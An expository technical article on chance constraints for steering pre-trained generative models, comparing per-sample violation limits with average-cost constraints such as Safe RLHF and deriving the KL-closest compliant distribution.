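# Limiting the probability that a pre-trained generative model produces undesired outputs: chance constraints

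## What does it mean to limit the probability of an undesired output?

A pre-trained generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, images, molecules or robot plans. It produces them at random, so the same request can give different results. Some will be results the operator does not want, such as a made-up fact, a violent picture or a path that runs through a wall. A chance constraint requires the probability of an undesired output to stay at or below a limit the operator chooses, such as one in a thousand.

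Mathematically, the pre-trained model, or base model, is a probability distribution p0 over possible outputs, and anyone who has the model can draw samples from it. Steering means changing the model, either by further training (fine-tuning) or by altering how it samples, which gives a new distribution q. A chance constraint applies to q as a whole, so no single output can satisfy or violate it.

### Where the randomness comes in

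Autoregressive language models, the kind behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the program draws one. Engineers can steer such a model by retraining its weights, changing the token probabilities before the draw, or screening finished replies. The violation probability depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, because settings such as temperature flatten or sharpen the token probabilities. With the randomness switched off, each prompt has only one reply, so the probability that the reply is bad is either 0 or 1.

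Diffusion models, often used to generate images, start from pure noise and remove it over many steps, using a network trained to predict the noise in corrupted examples. The standard version also adds a little fresh noise at nearly every step. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines the starting noise and all the later noise into one long random vector. That vector determines the output, so an engineer can control the output by changing the noise, without changing the network.

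Flow matching also begins with a random point, but a learned velocity field carries that point to the finished output. In the basic version, only the starting point is random. Steering can either retrain the field or push the point off its course during sampling. The argument for pushing the point is largely that retraining takes a lot of compute. *ConicFlow* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid fine-tuning, and treats the push as a control problem.

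### Violations, and the limit on them

The operator first needs a criterion, a rule that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. Often the rule consists of a score c(x) and a threshold τ. A classifier might rate the toxicity of a reply between 0 and 1, for example, and the operator might object to anything above 0.8. An output that breaks the criterion is a violation, and V is the set of all of them, in this case every x with c(x) > τ. The violation probability q(V) is the chance that one sample from the steered model lands in V. The chance constraint is then

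q(V) ≤ ε

for a level ε that the operator chooses. Setting ε = 0 turns it into a hard constraint, which permits no violations at all.

The probability q(V) is also the mean, over samples from q, of an indicator function that equals 1 on violations and 0 on everything else. This differs from the mean score E[c(x)]. Most fine-tuning controls a mean score or an expected reward, but a model can meet a limit on E[c(x)] and still violate the criterion often.

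*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies a chance constraint to question answering. The output is an answer, and the violation is a hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. A checker returns yes or no for each answer rather than a score. Suppose a model answers the same question a thousand times, and thirty of the answers name a battle that never took place. Its violation probability on that question is roughly 3 percent, so it almost certainly fails a limit of ε = 0.01.

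Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a diffusion model, trained on expert demonstrations, to propose short stretches of a robot's path. An obstacle is then placed where the demonstrations used to pass. The base model still gives the blocked route a high probability, because nothing in its training data ruled that route out. For each rule that a path must obey, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define a number that is positive when the path breaks the rule. The largest of these numbers can serve as the score, with zero as the threshold. A violation is a bad proposal but not yet a collision, because the controller draws a batch of paths, checks them, carries out only the first move of one that passed, and plans again.

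Robots and chatbots usually have to follow several rules at once, and ε can limit either the probability of breaking each rule or the probability of breaking any of them. Mohandas uses the second, stricter limit, so an output that breaks any rule counts as a violation. The difference can be large. If a model breaks each of ten rules with probability 1 percent, the probability that an output breaks at least one is between 1 and 10 percent, depending on how much the failures overlap.

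The level ε also applies to a single sample, but systems draw many. At ε = 0.01, a model exactly at its limit has a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in a hundred independent samples. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the violation is, which the constraint doesn't take into account. A slightly toxic reply and an appalling one count the same if both exceed the threshold.

### Why stay close to the base model?

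Taken alone, a chance constraint is too easy to satisfy. A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt has a violation probability of zero under almost any safety criterion, and nobody would want it. So the usual formulation adds a second demand, that the steered model remain as close as possible to the base model. The standard measure of closeness is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

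KL(q‖p0) = E[ log( q(x) / p0(x) ) ], with x drawn from q.

One can estimate the divergence by drawing outputs from the steered model and averaging the logarithm of how many times more likely steering has made each one. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the steered model can produce outputs the base model never would. Suppose the base model gave the stock refusal once in a thousand draws on some prompt. The chatbot that always refuses has made that reply a thousand times more likely, so its divergence on the prompt is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If steering makes no output more than twice as likely, the divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

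Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, study a general version of this problem. They choose a desired value for a statistic of the outputs, such as the fraction in a given class, and look for the model with that value that is closest to the pre-trained model in KL divergence. In a chance constraint, the class is V, the set of undesired outputs, and the fraction has an upper limit instead of an exact value.

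Staying close to p0 matters because p0 contains everything useful in the base model, including its fluency and variety. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how a model optimized hard for a reward often suffers mode collapse, generating only a few kinds of output, and how its distribution drifts away from the original. The usual remedy is KL regularization, which engineers implement in diffusion and flow models as a penalty on changes to the velocity field. Passaro and colleagues object that this penalty restrains the outputs only indirectly, through the sampling process.

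KL divergence is not symmetric, and the literature uses it in both directions. Values from the two directions are not comparable, even when both are labelled "KL". *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) measures the divergence from the training-data distribution to the model, averaging over the data. This divergence is infinite when the model can never produce something that the data contain, so if some of the training data break the rule, no perfectly compliant model has a finite divergence. KL(q‖p0), in contrast, stays finite when the steered model drops an output altogether, as long as other outputs remain to take up the probability.

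### From heating oil to generated outputs

Chance constraints come from operations research, the mathematics of planning, where "programming" means choosing the best plan under given restrictions. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recount how the idea arose when Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were building a model for Standard Oil of New Jersey to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil, for which demand depended on the weather. They first treated the problem as a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst weather an opponent could choose, but this credited the weather with "clairvoyant malevolence". Company policy was to meet all demand, but in some weather demand would exceed what the company could supply, as had already happened several times. They needed a way to write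 down a policy that holds almost always.

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented the method for planning over time, and Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, put its essence in a sentence: it admits random variation in the data and permits violations up to specified probability limits. Miller and Wagner in 1965 and Prékopa in 1970 developed the theory further. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, credit these authors and give the form that is now standard. The planner chooses a decision x to minimise a cost f(x), subject to

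Prob{ F(x, ξ) ≤ 0 } ≥ 1 − α,

where ξ is the random part of the world and F(x, ξ) ≤ 0 says that the restrictions hold. With heating oil, x would be the production schedule and ξ the weather.

In that problem, the planner picks one x, whose outcome then depends on the weather, and cannot change the distribution of ξ. With a generative model, the output itself is random, and the engineer chooses its distribution. This makes the problem easier in one respect. Nemirovski and Shapiro warn that the set of decisions meeting a chance constraint is often not convex (a mixture of two acceptable decisions may be unacceptable), which makes the best one hard to find. The violation probability q(V), by contrast, is the total probability that q places on V, so a mixture of two distributions that each meet the limit also meets it. The problem becomes hard again when a neural network has to represent q, because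 q(V) depends on the network's weights in a complicated way.

The contrast with the older work is less sharp than this suggests. Charnes and Cooper's decisions were often rules that react to data as they arrive, and Charnes and colleagues also allow randomised rules. The 1959 method first finds the optimal probability distributions, then approximates them as closely as possible with decision rules of a prescribed form. This is close to finding the ideal q and then training a network to match it.

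### Probability over what?

The
 statement "the probability of a violation is at most 1 percent" is incomplete unless the reader knows what is being drawn at random. Papers on generative models use at least three different choices, and they do not always specify which.

One answer holds the prompt fixed and lets only the sampling vary. This is the definition in Mohandas's work, where each input x has its own violation probability R(x) and its own limit ε(x). An example: *if a user asks this particular question over and over, at most 1 percent of the answers are fabricated.*

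Another draws both the prompt and one output for it at random. An example is *of all the answers the service gives this month, at most 1 percent are fabricated.* This is a weaker promise to any individual user. If 990 of a thousand equally common questions never produce a fabrication and the other ten do so half the time, the violation probability across all traffic is 0.5 percent. That is within the limit, but anyone who asks one of those ten questions has a 50 percent chance of getting a fabrication. Mohandas criticises several existing methods of risk control for offering only this averaged protection. The 1972 survey already separates constraints on total probability from constraints on conditional probability, given what the planner has observed so far. For a model that takes no prompt, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent.

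The remaining probability concerns the data used to train or test the model. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, consider a learning algorithm a that receives a random data set D and returns a solution a(D). They require

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is positive when the solution behaves badly. In one of their tests, on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the solution is a rule for dosing insulin, and g is positive when the new rule causes more dangerously low blood sugar than the old one. An example, with δ = 0.05: *if we collected fresh data and reran the algorithm many times, at most 5 percent of the runs would return a more harmful dosing rule.* Nothing in that sentence says that 5 percent of days go badly. A harmful rule may do its damage every week, and an acceptable one still allows some bad days.

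The confidence level 1 − δ usually applies to a bound on the violation probability: with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the data, q(V) ≤ ε. Tests on finitely many samples give guarantees of this form, and the number of samples they need depends on both ε and δ. Choosing a smaller δ increases confidence in the bound but does not change how often the model produces undesired outputs.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) fits none of the three. It fine-tunes language models under a chance constraint whose probability is taken over a set of safety examples, each a prompt with a desirable reply. The constraint limits the fraction of examples on which fine-tuning makes that reply less likely, counting only those where this drop exceeds a threshold. The constraint doesn't involve sampling from the model, so the fraction it limits is related to how often the model gives harmful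 answers but is not the same number.

The notation can be confusing because the letter α stands for the probability of success in one tradition and of failure in another, and δ can be either a failure rate or one minus the confidence level.

| Work | What is random | Requirement in its own letters |
|---|---|---|
| Charnes and colleagues | The environment, such as demand | Restriction holds with probability at least α |
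| Nemirovski and Shapiro | The environment | Restriction holds with probability at least 1 − α |
| Mohandas | The answer to one fixed prompt | Violation probability at most ε(x) |
| Huan and colleagues | The generated sample | Constraint holds with probability at least b |
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | The path proposed in the current situation | Failure rate regulated around a prescribed maximum δ |
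| Entesari and Fazlyab | The safety example | Degradation at most τ with probability at least 1 − α |
| Thomas and colleagues | The training data | Solution is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ |

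## Why can a model pass an average limit and still produce many undesired outputs?

Suppose the score c(x) is 0 for 85 percent of a model's outputs and 6 for the other 15 percent. The mean score is 0.9, so the model meets the average constraint E[c(x)] ≤ 1. But if the operator objects to any score above 5, 15 percent of the outputs are violations. Each violation is 5 above the limit on the mean, and five outputs that score 0 are enough to offset it because each is 1 below the limit.

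### How much room does a mean limit leave?

Entesari and Fazlyab prove a general version of this (Proposition 2.1). Let μ be the limit on the mean, τ a threshold above μ, and α any rate for which ατ < μ. Then some non-negative score has a mean of at most μ and still exceeds τ with probability at least α.

The proof constructs such a score by giving a fraction α of the outputs the score τ + η, where η is positive, and giving all the others 0. The mean is then α(τ + η), and the probability of exceeding τ is exactly α. Because ατ is less than μ, a small enough η keeps the mean at or below μ. The example above has μ = 1, τ = 5, α = 0.15 and η = 1.

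With μ = 1 and τ = 5, the proposition covers every rate below 20 percent. Markov's inequality rules out the rest. If scores are never negative, then c(x) is at least τ times the indicator of a violation, whatever the output x. For a violation the score exceeds τ, and for anything else the right-hand side is 0. Taking means of both sides gives

E[c(x)] ≥ τ · q(V), and therefore q(V) ≤ E[c(x)] / τ.

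A violation scores strictly more than τ, so the violation probability must be less than μ/τ. Together, the two results show that a mean limit of 1 allows any violation probability below 20 percent, but not 20 percent or more.

When scores are non-negative, a limit on the mean also limits violations, and the operator can tighten it until the bound is small enough. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 1 percent at τ = 5, the operator must limit the mean to 0.05. This works for any distribution of non-negative scores, but it rejects many good models. For example, a model that scores 0.5 on every output stays far below the threshold, but is rejected because its mean is ten times the limit.

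This is a practical problem because classifiers seldom give harmless outputs a score of exactly zero. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train a classifier that scores a chatbot's replies between 0 and 1. Two of the safe replies they print score 0.05 and 0.35. If an operator used Markov's inequality to guarantee that at most 1 percent of replies scored above 0.5, the mean score could be no higher than 0.005. A chatbot whose replies all scored 0.05 or 0.35 would exceed that mean, even though none of its replies scored above 0.5.

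### Scores below zero, and rewards

If scores can be negative, a limit on the mean does not bound the share of undesired outputs. Suppose 90 percent of outputs are undesired and score 6, and the rest score −50. The mean is 0.4, which is below a limit of 1. If the good outputs scored even lower, an even larger share could be undesired without the mean exceeding the limit.

Knowing the lowest possible score brings back a bound of sorts. If no score is below −B, then c(x) + B is non-negative, and Markov's inequality gives

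q(V) ≤ (μ + B) / (τ + B).

For B = 50, μ = 1 and τ = 5, that is 93 percent. Entesari and Fazlyab state their proposition for a non-negative score, but the measure of degradation they use in fine-tuning can be negative, since training may make a safe reply more likely. A limit on the mean of this measure therefore gives even less protection than their proposition suggests.

Expected reward has the same weakness. Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.7 on every output, while a second earns 1 on 90 percent of outputs and −1 on the other 10 percent. The second has a higher mean reward, 0.8, so training for expected reward favours it. If a negative reward marks a violation, the second model violates the criterion on 10 percent of its outputs and the first never does, yet only the second would meet a requirement that the mean reward be at least 0.75.

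### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an average constraint that many methods for making chatbots safer share. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the chatbot toward replies with a high predicted reward. For *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model C, designed to be positive for unsafe replies and negative for safe ones.

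Dai and colleagues begin with a hard constraint, C ≤ 0 for every reply to every prompt. They find this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they train under the constraint E[C] + d ≤ 0 instead. They describe the constant d as a way to control the probability of a harmful reply. The expectation is over prompts as well as replies, so a model that satisfies the constraint may violate it when the mix of prompts changes.

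An average limit controls the probability of a violation only loosely. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) studies the same average constraint and assumes that costs lie between −C_max and C_max. With this range, a threshold of 0 and a mean cost of at most −d, the bound above gives a violation probability of at most 1 − d/C_max. When d = 0, the bound is 100 percent and therefore uninformative. For the bound to guarantee a probability of at most 1 percent, d would have to be at least 0.99 C_max, so the average reply would have to be almost as safe as the cost scale allows.

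The cost model's training adds to the problem because its objective treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that a reply is unsafe, which puts C on a log-odds scale. A cost of −5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7 percent, and a cost of −10 to 0.005 percent. Few operators would care about the difference, but moving one reply from −5 to −10 lowers the total by 5 points. That is enough to offset a reply with a cost of 5, which is almost certainly unsafe.

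Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the reply to one prompt has a safety cost of −10 and the reply to another has a safety cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, which is under the limit of 0 even though the second reply is unsafe.

The offsetting also affects training. Safe RLHF enforces its limit by multiplying the cost by a penalty weight λ, which rises while the mean cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Training then does little to reduce the remaining unsafe replies. Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose mean cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

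Their remedy, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so safe replies count as 0 and cannot offset harmful ones. The table shows results for two chatbots, before safety training and after each method. The middle columns use the cost model of Dai and colleagues. The last column gives GPT-4's judgement on a mostly different set of prompts.

| Chatbot and training | Mean cost | Replies with cost above 0 | Replies GPT-4 judged unsafe |
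|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a real example of this problem. Its mean cost is almost 7 points below the limit, but nearly a quarter of its replies break the rule that applies to each reply.

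The table is weaker evidence that offsetting explains the whole gap between the methods. RePO also reached lower mean costs, and for each chatbot the mean and the violation rate fell together. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of replacing C with max(C, 0), but RePO also uses a penalty weight that can never fall during training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a heavier penalty.

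Training under an average constraint can also end with few violations. Crowdworkers labeled chatbot replies to Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, and the share labeled harmful fell from 53.08 percent for the original chatbot to 2.45 percent after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Nobody had set 2.45 percent as a target, and the constraint would have allowed a much higher rate. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the chatbot and added the successful attacks to its training prompts, which probably contributed to the drop.

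### Later versions of the constraint

Much of the later work makes the average constraint easier to impose or more certain to hold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and uses the framework of Thomas and colleagues to provide that guarantee. The "high confidence" in the title is therefore confidence that the average meets the limit. It does not restrict the share of harmful replies any more than the average constraint does.

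Du and colleagues reduce the number of models to train from three to two and prove bounds on how far the result can exceed the average limit. They state that this limit relaxes the rule they would like, which is a cost of at most 0 for every reply.

Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable weight λ with a fixed one and apply the penalty only when the mean cost is over its limit. If the fixed weight is large enough, the best model under this penalty exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen margin. The formula resembles RePO's, but it averages the costs before setting negative values to zero. With a limit of 0 and the replies that cost −10 and 5, RePO first turns the costs into 0 and 5 and then averages them, for a penalty of 2.5. Averaging first gives −2.5, so there is no penalty.

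Despite the word "certifiable" in the title, Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. They avoid a per-sample rule because it would require optimising against the worst possible reply. That is a fair objection to a hard constraint, but they do not consider a chance constraint, which controls individual outputs without requiring all of them to comply.

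In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the Safe RLHF constraint during sampling, without retraining the model. They use a small set of prompts to find a suitable λ, then score candidate replies by r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. Under the ideal solution, a harmful reply becomes more likely relative to a harmless one whenever its extra reward exceeds λ times its extra cost. If the best model for reward alone already has a low enough mean cost, λ is 0 and cost doesn't affect the score. Chittepu and colleagues describe the result as a soft constraint on expected cost, and even that holds exactly only for the ideal distribution over complete replies. They call the score a heuristic for methods that steer one token at a time.

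### Expected rewards in diffusion models

The usual objective for steering a diffusion model is also an average, the expected cost plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, point out that a model steered toward molecules that are stable on average may still propose some very unstable ones, and that a robot planner with good average performance may occasionally produce a dangerous path. Liang and Yu add a term to the objective for the mean cost of the worst outputs, known as CVaR.

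Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, turn the average into an explicit constraint. Given rewards r₁ to r_m, they look for the model q that minimises

KL(q‖p0), subject to E[r_i(x)] ≥ b_i for every i.

The operator chooses the level b_i for each reward, and Khalafi and colleagues argue that such levels are easier to interpret than the weights in a weighted sum. The constraints require each mean reward to reach its level, and the objective keeps the change to the model as small as the constraints allow, but neither determines how many outputs have a low reward.

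The share of undesired outputs that remains under an average limit depends on what else the base model produces. Suppose a base model earns a reward of −1 on 20 percent of its outputs (the undesired ones), 0 on 50 percent and 1 on 30 percent, and the operator requires a mean of 0.5. Khalafi and colleagues show that the solution is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each output by e^(λr), where r is its reward, and rescales the total to 1. The tilt reduces the undesired outputs to about 6 percent. If the base model instead earned −1 on 40 percent of its outputs and 1 on the other 60 percent, a mean of exactly 0.5 would leave 25 percent of outputs undesired, about four times as many.

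When there are several rewards, outputs can also offset one another across criteria. For example, half of the images might be beautiful but ignore the prompt, while the other half follow the prompt but are ugly. If each reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, both means are 0.5. The model then meets a requirement of at least 0.5 on each mean, even though every image fails one of the two criteria.

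### A violation probability is also an average

The violation probability is itself an average, the mean of an indicator that is 1 when an output is undesired and 0 otherwise. The argument against relying on averages can therefore seem to apply to chance constraints as well.

How much good outputs can offset bad ones depends on the quantity being averaged. The indicator is 0 for every acceptable output, however good, and 1 for every violation, however slight. An excellent output therefore offsets no more than an adequate one, and at ε = 0.01 it always takes 99 acceptable outputs to offset one violation. With the score in the opening example it took five, and with the costs of Peng and colleagues a single reply at −10 offsets two at 5.

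A chance constraint fits the framework of Khalafi and colleagues without any change. If the reward is 1 on acceptable outputs and 0 on violations, requiring a mean reward of at least 1 − ε limits the probability of a violation to ε. The mathematics of average constraints then applies, including the exponential tilt. Training is difficult because this reward is flat on both sides of the threshold between acceptable outputs and violations, so it gives gradient descent no direction. A graded score does provide a direction, which helps explain why engineers often average one instead.

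### When an average limit is the better choice

The indicator does not measure how bad a violation is, which is sometimes what the operator most needs to know. Suppose the score is the cost of correcting a faulty output. One model produces a fault costing 1,000 dollars in 1 percent of cases, and another produces a fault costing 6 dollars in 3 percent. With a threshold of 5 dollars and ε = 0.02, the first model satisfies the chance constraint and the second violates it. But the first model's mean cost is 10 dollars per output, while the second's is 18 cents. Over a million outputs, that is about 10 million dollars against 180,000, so an operator who pays for the corrections should limit the mean.

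Average limits are also appropriate when outputs are meant to compensate for one another. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a diffusion model to divide transmission power among the users of a wireless network. Because the signals interfere, there may be no single allocation that gives every user the data rate they need, but the network can alternate between allocations. If two users each need an average rate of 1, and each gets 2.5 half of the time and nothing the other half, both average 1.25, which is enough. Requiring every allocation to meet both users' needs would rule out this arrangement, because one user is always without service. The paper treats investment portfolios the same way, with limits on expected risk.

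The wireless network example has the same structure as the one where each image fails one of two tests, but a network user receives many allocations in turn and benefits from their average. A person who asks for an image usually gets just one. Chatbot safety is closer to the image example, because a very cautious reply to one user does not make up for a dangerous reply to another.

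## Which distribution meets the limit with the least change to the pre-trained model?

If the base model's violation probability p = p0(V) is at most ε, the model already meets the limit and needs no change. Otherwise, of all the distributions q that satisfy q(V) ≤ ε, the one closest to the base model in KL divergence multiplies the probability of every violation by ε/p and the probability of every other output by (1 − ε)/(1 − p). Suppose a chatbot fabricates 10 percent of its answers to a question, and the limit is 1 percent. Each fabricated answer becomes a tenth as likely, and each of the other answers becomes 1.1 times as likely.

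### Why no other distribution is closer

Any distribution q consists of a violation probability, s = q(V), and two conditional distributions. One of these, q(·|V), gives the relative probabilities of the violations, and the other, q(·|A), does the same for the set A of acceptable outputs. For a violation x, q(x) = s · q(x|V) and p0(x) = p · p0(x|V), so

log( q(x)/p0(x) ) = log(s/p) + log( q(x|V)/p0(x|V) ).

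For an acceptable output, 1 − s and 1 − p take the place of s and p, and A takes the place of V. Averaging over q gives

KL(q‖p0) = d(s) + s · KL( q(·|V) ‖ p0(·|V) ) + (1 − s) · KL( q(·|A) ‖ p0(·|A) ),

where d(s) = s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log( (1 − s)/(1 − p) ).

The last two terms measure how far steering has changed the relative probabilities inside V and inside A. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when those relative probabilities are unchanged. So for any s, the q that changes the model least keeps them unchanged, and only d(s) remains. Its derivative is log[ s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s)) ], which is negative whenever s is below p. Therefore d(s) falls as s rises toward p, and the best choice is the largest value the limit allows, s = ε.

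This also shows that any model meeting the limit must have a divergence of at least d(ε) from the pre-trained model, however it is built. The same bound follows from the data-processing inequality, by which passing two distributions through the same map cannot increase the divergence between them. Here the map labels each output "violation" or "acceptable". *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (2026) uses the same inequality with a generator that maps random noise to scenarios.

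Philosophers call the formula Jeffrey's rule, a way to revise beliefs when evidence changes the probability of an event without settling whether it happened. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, explain that the rule is valid exactly when the probabilities conditional on each cell of a partition stay the same. In a chance constraint, the cells are V and A. When ε = 0, the rule becomes ordinary conditioning, and q is the base model's distribution given that the output is acceptable.

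### What λ means

The same solution is an exponential tilt of the base model, with the indicator of a violation, written 1_V, in the exponent:

q(x) = p0(x) · exp( −λ · 1_V(x) ) / Z, with Z = 1 − p + p·e^(−λ).

The number Z rescales the total to 1. Requiring q(V) = ε fixes the dual variable:

λ = log[ p(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − p)) ].

The tilt divides the odds of a violation by e^λ. In the chatbot example, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so λ = log 11, or about 2.40. An operator could sample from exactly this q by keeping every acceptable reply and keeping each fabricated one with probability 1/11.

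λ is also a price. The derivative of d at ε is −λ, so each further reduction in the limit costs about λ times its size. Tightening the chatbot's limit from 1 percent to 0.9 percent adds slightly more than 0.0024 nats. When the base model already meets the limit, the price is zero.

Smith and colleagues prove the general result. For a statistic h with a desired mean h*, the closest distribution is the tilt with αh(x) in the exponent, and the multiplier α is the value that maximises

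α·h* − log E[ e^(αh(x)) ], with x drawn from p0.

If h is the indicator, h* is ε and α is −λ, the maximum is at the λ above. The expectation uses only the base model, so an engineer can estimate λ before any training. If 100 of 1,000 base samples are violations, the estimate is log 11. If none are, there is no finite estimate.

When several rules each have their own limit, the tilt has one multiplier per rule, and estimating the multipliers jointly is harder. Smith and colleagues tried this on a test problem that required raising many independent probabilities from 0.5 to 0.8 at once. With more than 30 probabilities, the problem they had to solve to estimate the multipliers from samples usually had no solution.

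The value of λ depends on the direction of the divergence. Using the opposite direction, Huan and colleagues obtain the same reweighting of violations and acceptable outputs but a different multiplier,

λ = p/ε − (1 − p)/(1 − ε),

where p is now the share of the data that breaks the rule. For p = 0.10 and ε = 0.01 this is about 9.1, against 2.4 for KL(q‖p0). A penalty weight copied from one method into the other would miss the limit.

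The choice of λ also depends on whether the limit applies to all prompts together or to each one separately. If it applies to all traffic together and the mix of prompts stays fixed, the closest model uses the same λ for every prompt. In the service described earlier, ten of a thousand equally common questions produce a fabrication half the time and the others never do. To lower the overall rate from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, the tilt reduces the odds of a fabrication on those ten questions from 1:1 to 1:9, so each still produces one 10 percent of the time. A limit of 0.1 percent on each question separately would need λ = log 999, about 6.9, on those ten questions and zero on the rest.

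### The cost of meeting the limit

The cost of the optimum is d(ε):

ε log(ε/p) + (1 − ε) log( (1 − ε)/(1 − p) ).

| Base violation probability p | Limit ε | λ | Acceptable outputs become more likely by a factor of | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.40 | 1.10 | 0.071 |
| 0.10 | 0 | infinite | 1.11 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.98 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 6.79 | 9.90 | 2.22 |
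| 0.90 | 0 | infinite | 10.0 | 2.30 |

Meeting the limit requires little change when the base model mostly complies. KL(q‖p0) is an average over the steered model's outputs, nearly all of which are acceptable, so it depends mainly on how much more likely those outputs have become. At p = 0.10, each acceptable output becomes only 1.1 times as likely, because the probability taken from the violations is spread over the 90 percent of outputs that were already acceptable. At p = 0.90, the acceptable outputs start with only 10 percent of the probability and must end up with almost all of it, so each becomes nearly ten times as likely.

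The minimum KL divergence from the pre-trained model needed to meet a limit never exceeds −log(1 − p), the divergence needed to eliminate violations, where p is the pre-trained model's probability of a violation. For small p, this bound is close to p, so a model that breaks the rule 1 percent of the time can meet any limit with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. The last percentage point of violations requires the most divergence to remove. At p = 0.10, going from 10 percent to 1 percent requires 0.071 nats, and removing the final percentage point requires another 0.034.

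### Tilting by the score instead

The tilt that solves an average constraint, described earlier for rewards, uses the score c(x) in the exponent instead of the indicator. Suppose outputs score 0, 1 or 5, with base probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, and only a score of 5 is a violation. The mean score is 0.40.

| Distribution | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 5 (violation) | Mean score | Cost in nats |
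|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Score tilt, mean limit of 0.3 | 82.7% | 14.1% | 3.2% | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Score tilt, strong enough for 1% violations | 87.3% | 11.7% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.031 |
| Indicator tilt, 1% violations | 83.4% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 0.21 | 0.025 |

With a mean limit of 0.3, about 3.2 percent of outputs still violate the criterion. The operator can strengthen the score tilt until only 1 percent do, but this also reduces the outputs that score 1, which the criterion permits, from 15 percent to 11.7 percent. The indicator tilt reaches 1 percent with less change to the model and makes those outputs slightly more common. The difference between the two tilts is small, about 0.006 nats, and comes entirely from the score tilt changing the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs. That change matters more if the outputs that score 1 include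 something useful, such as frank medical answers that a toxicity classifier rates a little above zero.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue for the score tilt. They study which images activate a given internal feature of a vision model, so they want high scores, but the mathematics is the same. They prove that the tilt is at least as close to the base distribution as a hard cutoff, which keeps only images scoring above a threshold, when both reach the same mean score. In a two-dimensional test with a mean score of 6, the total variation distance from the base distribution (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event) was 0.31 for the tilt and 0.42 for the cutoff.

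That result does not conflict with the table, because Zhou and colleagues hold the mean fixed, while the last two rows of the table hold the violation probability fixed. If the score tilt is set to match the indicator tilt's mean of 0.21, it changes the pre-trained model by about 0.020 nats, less than the indicator tilt does, and 1.6 percent of outputs are still violations. The score tilt makes the least change when the limit is on the mean, and the indicator tilt does when the limit is on the violation probability.

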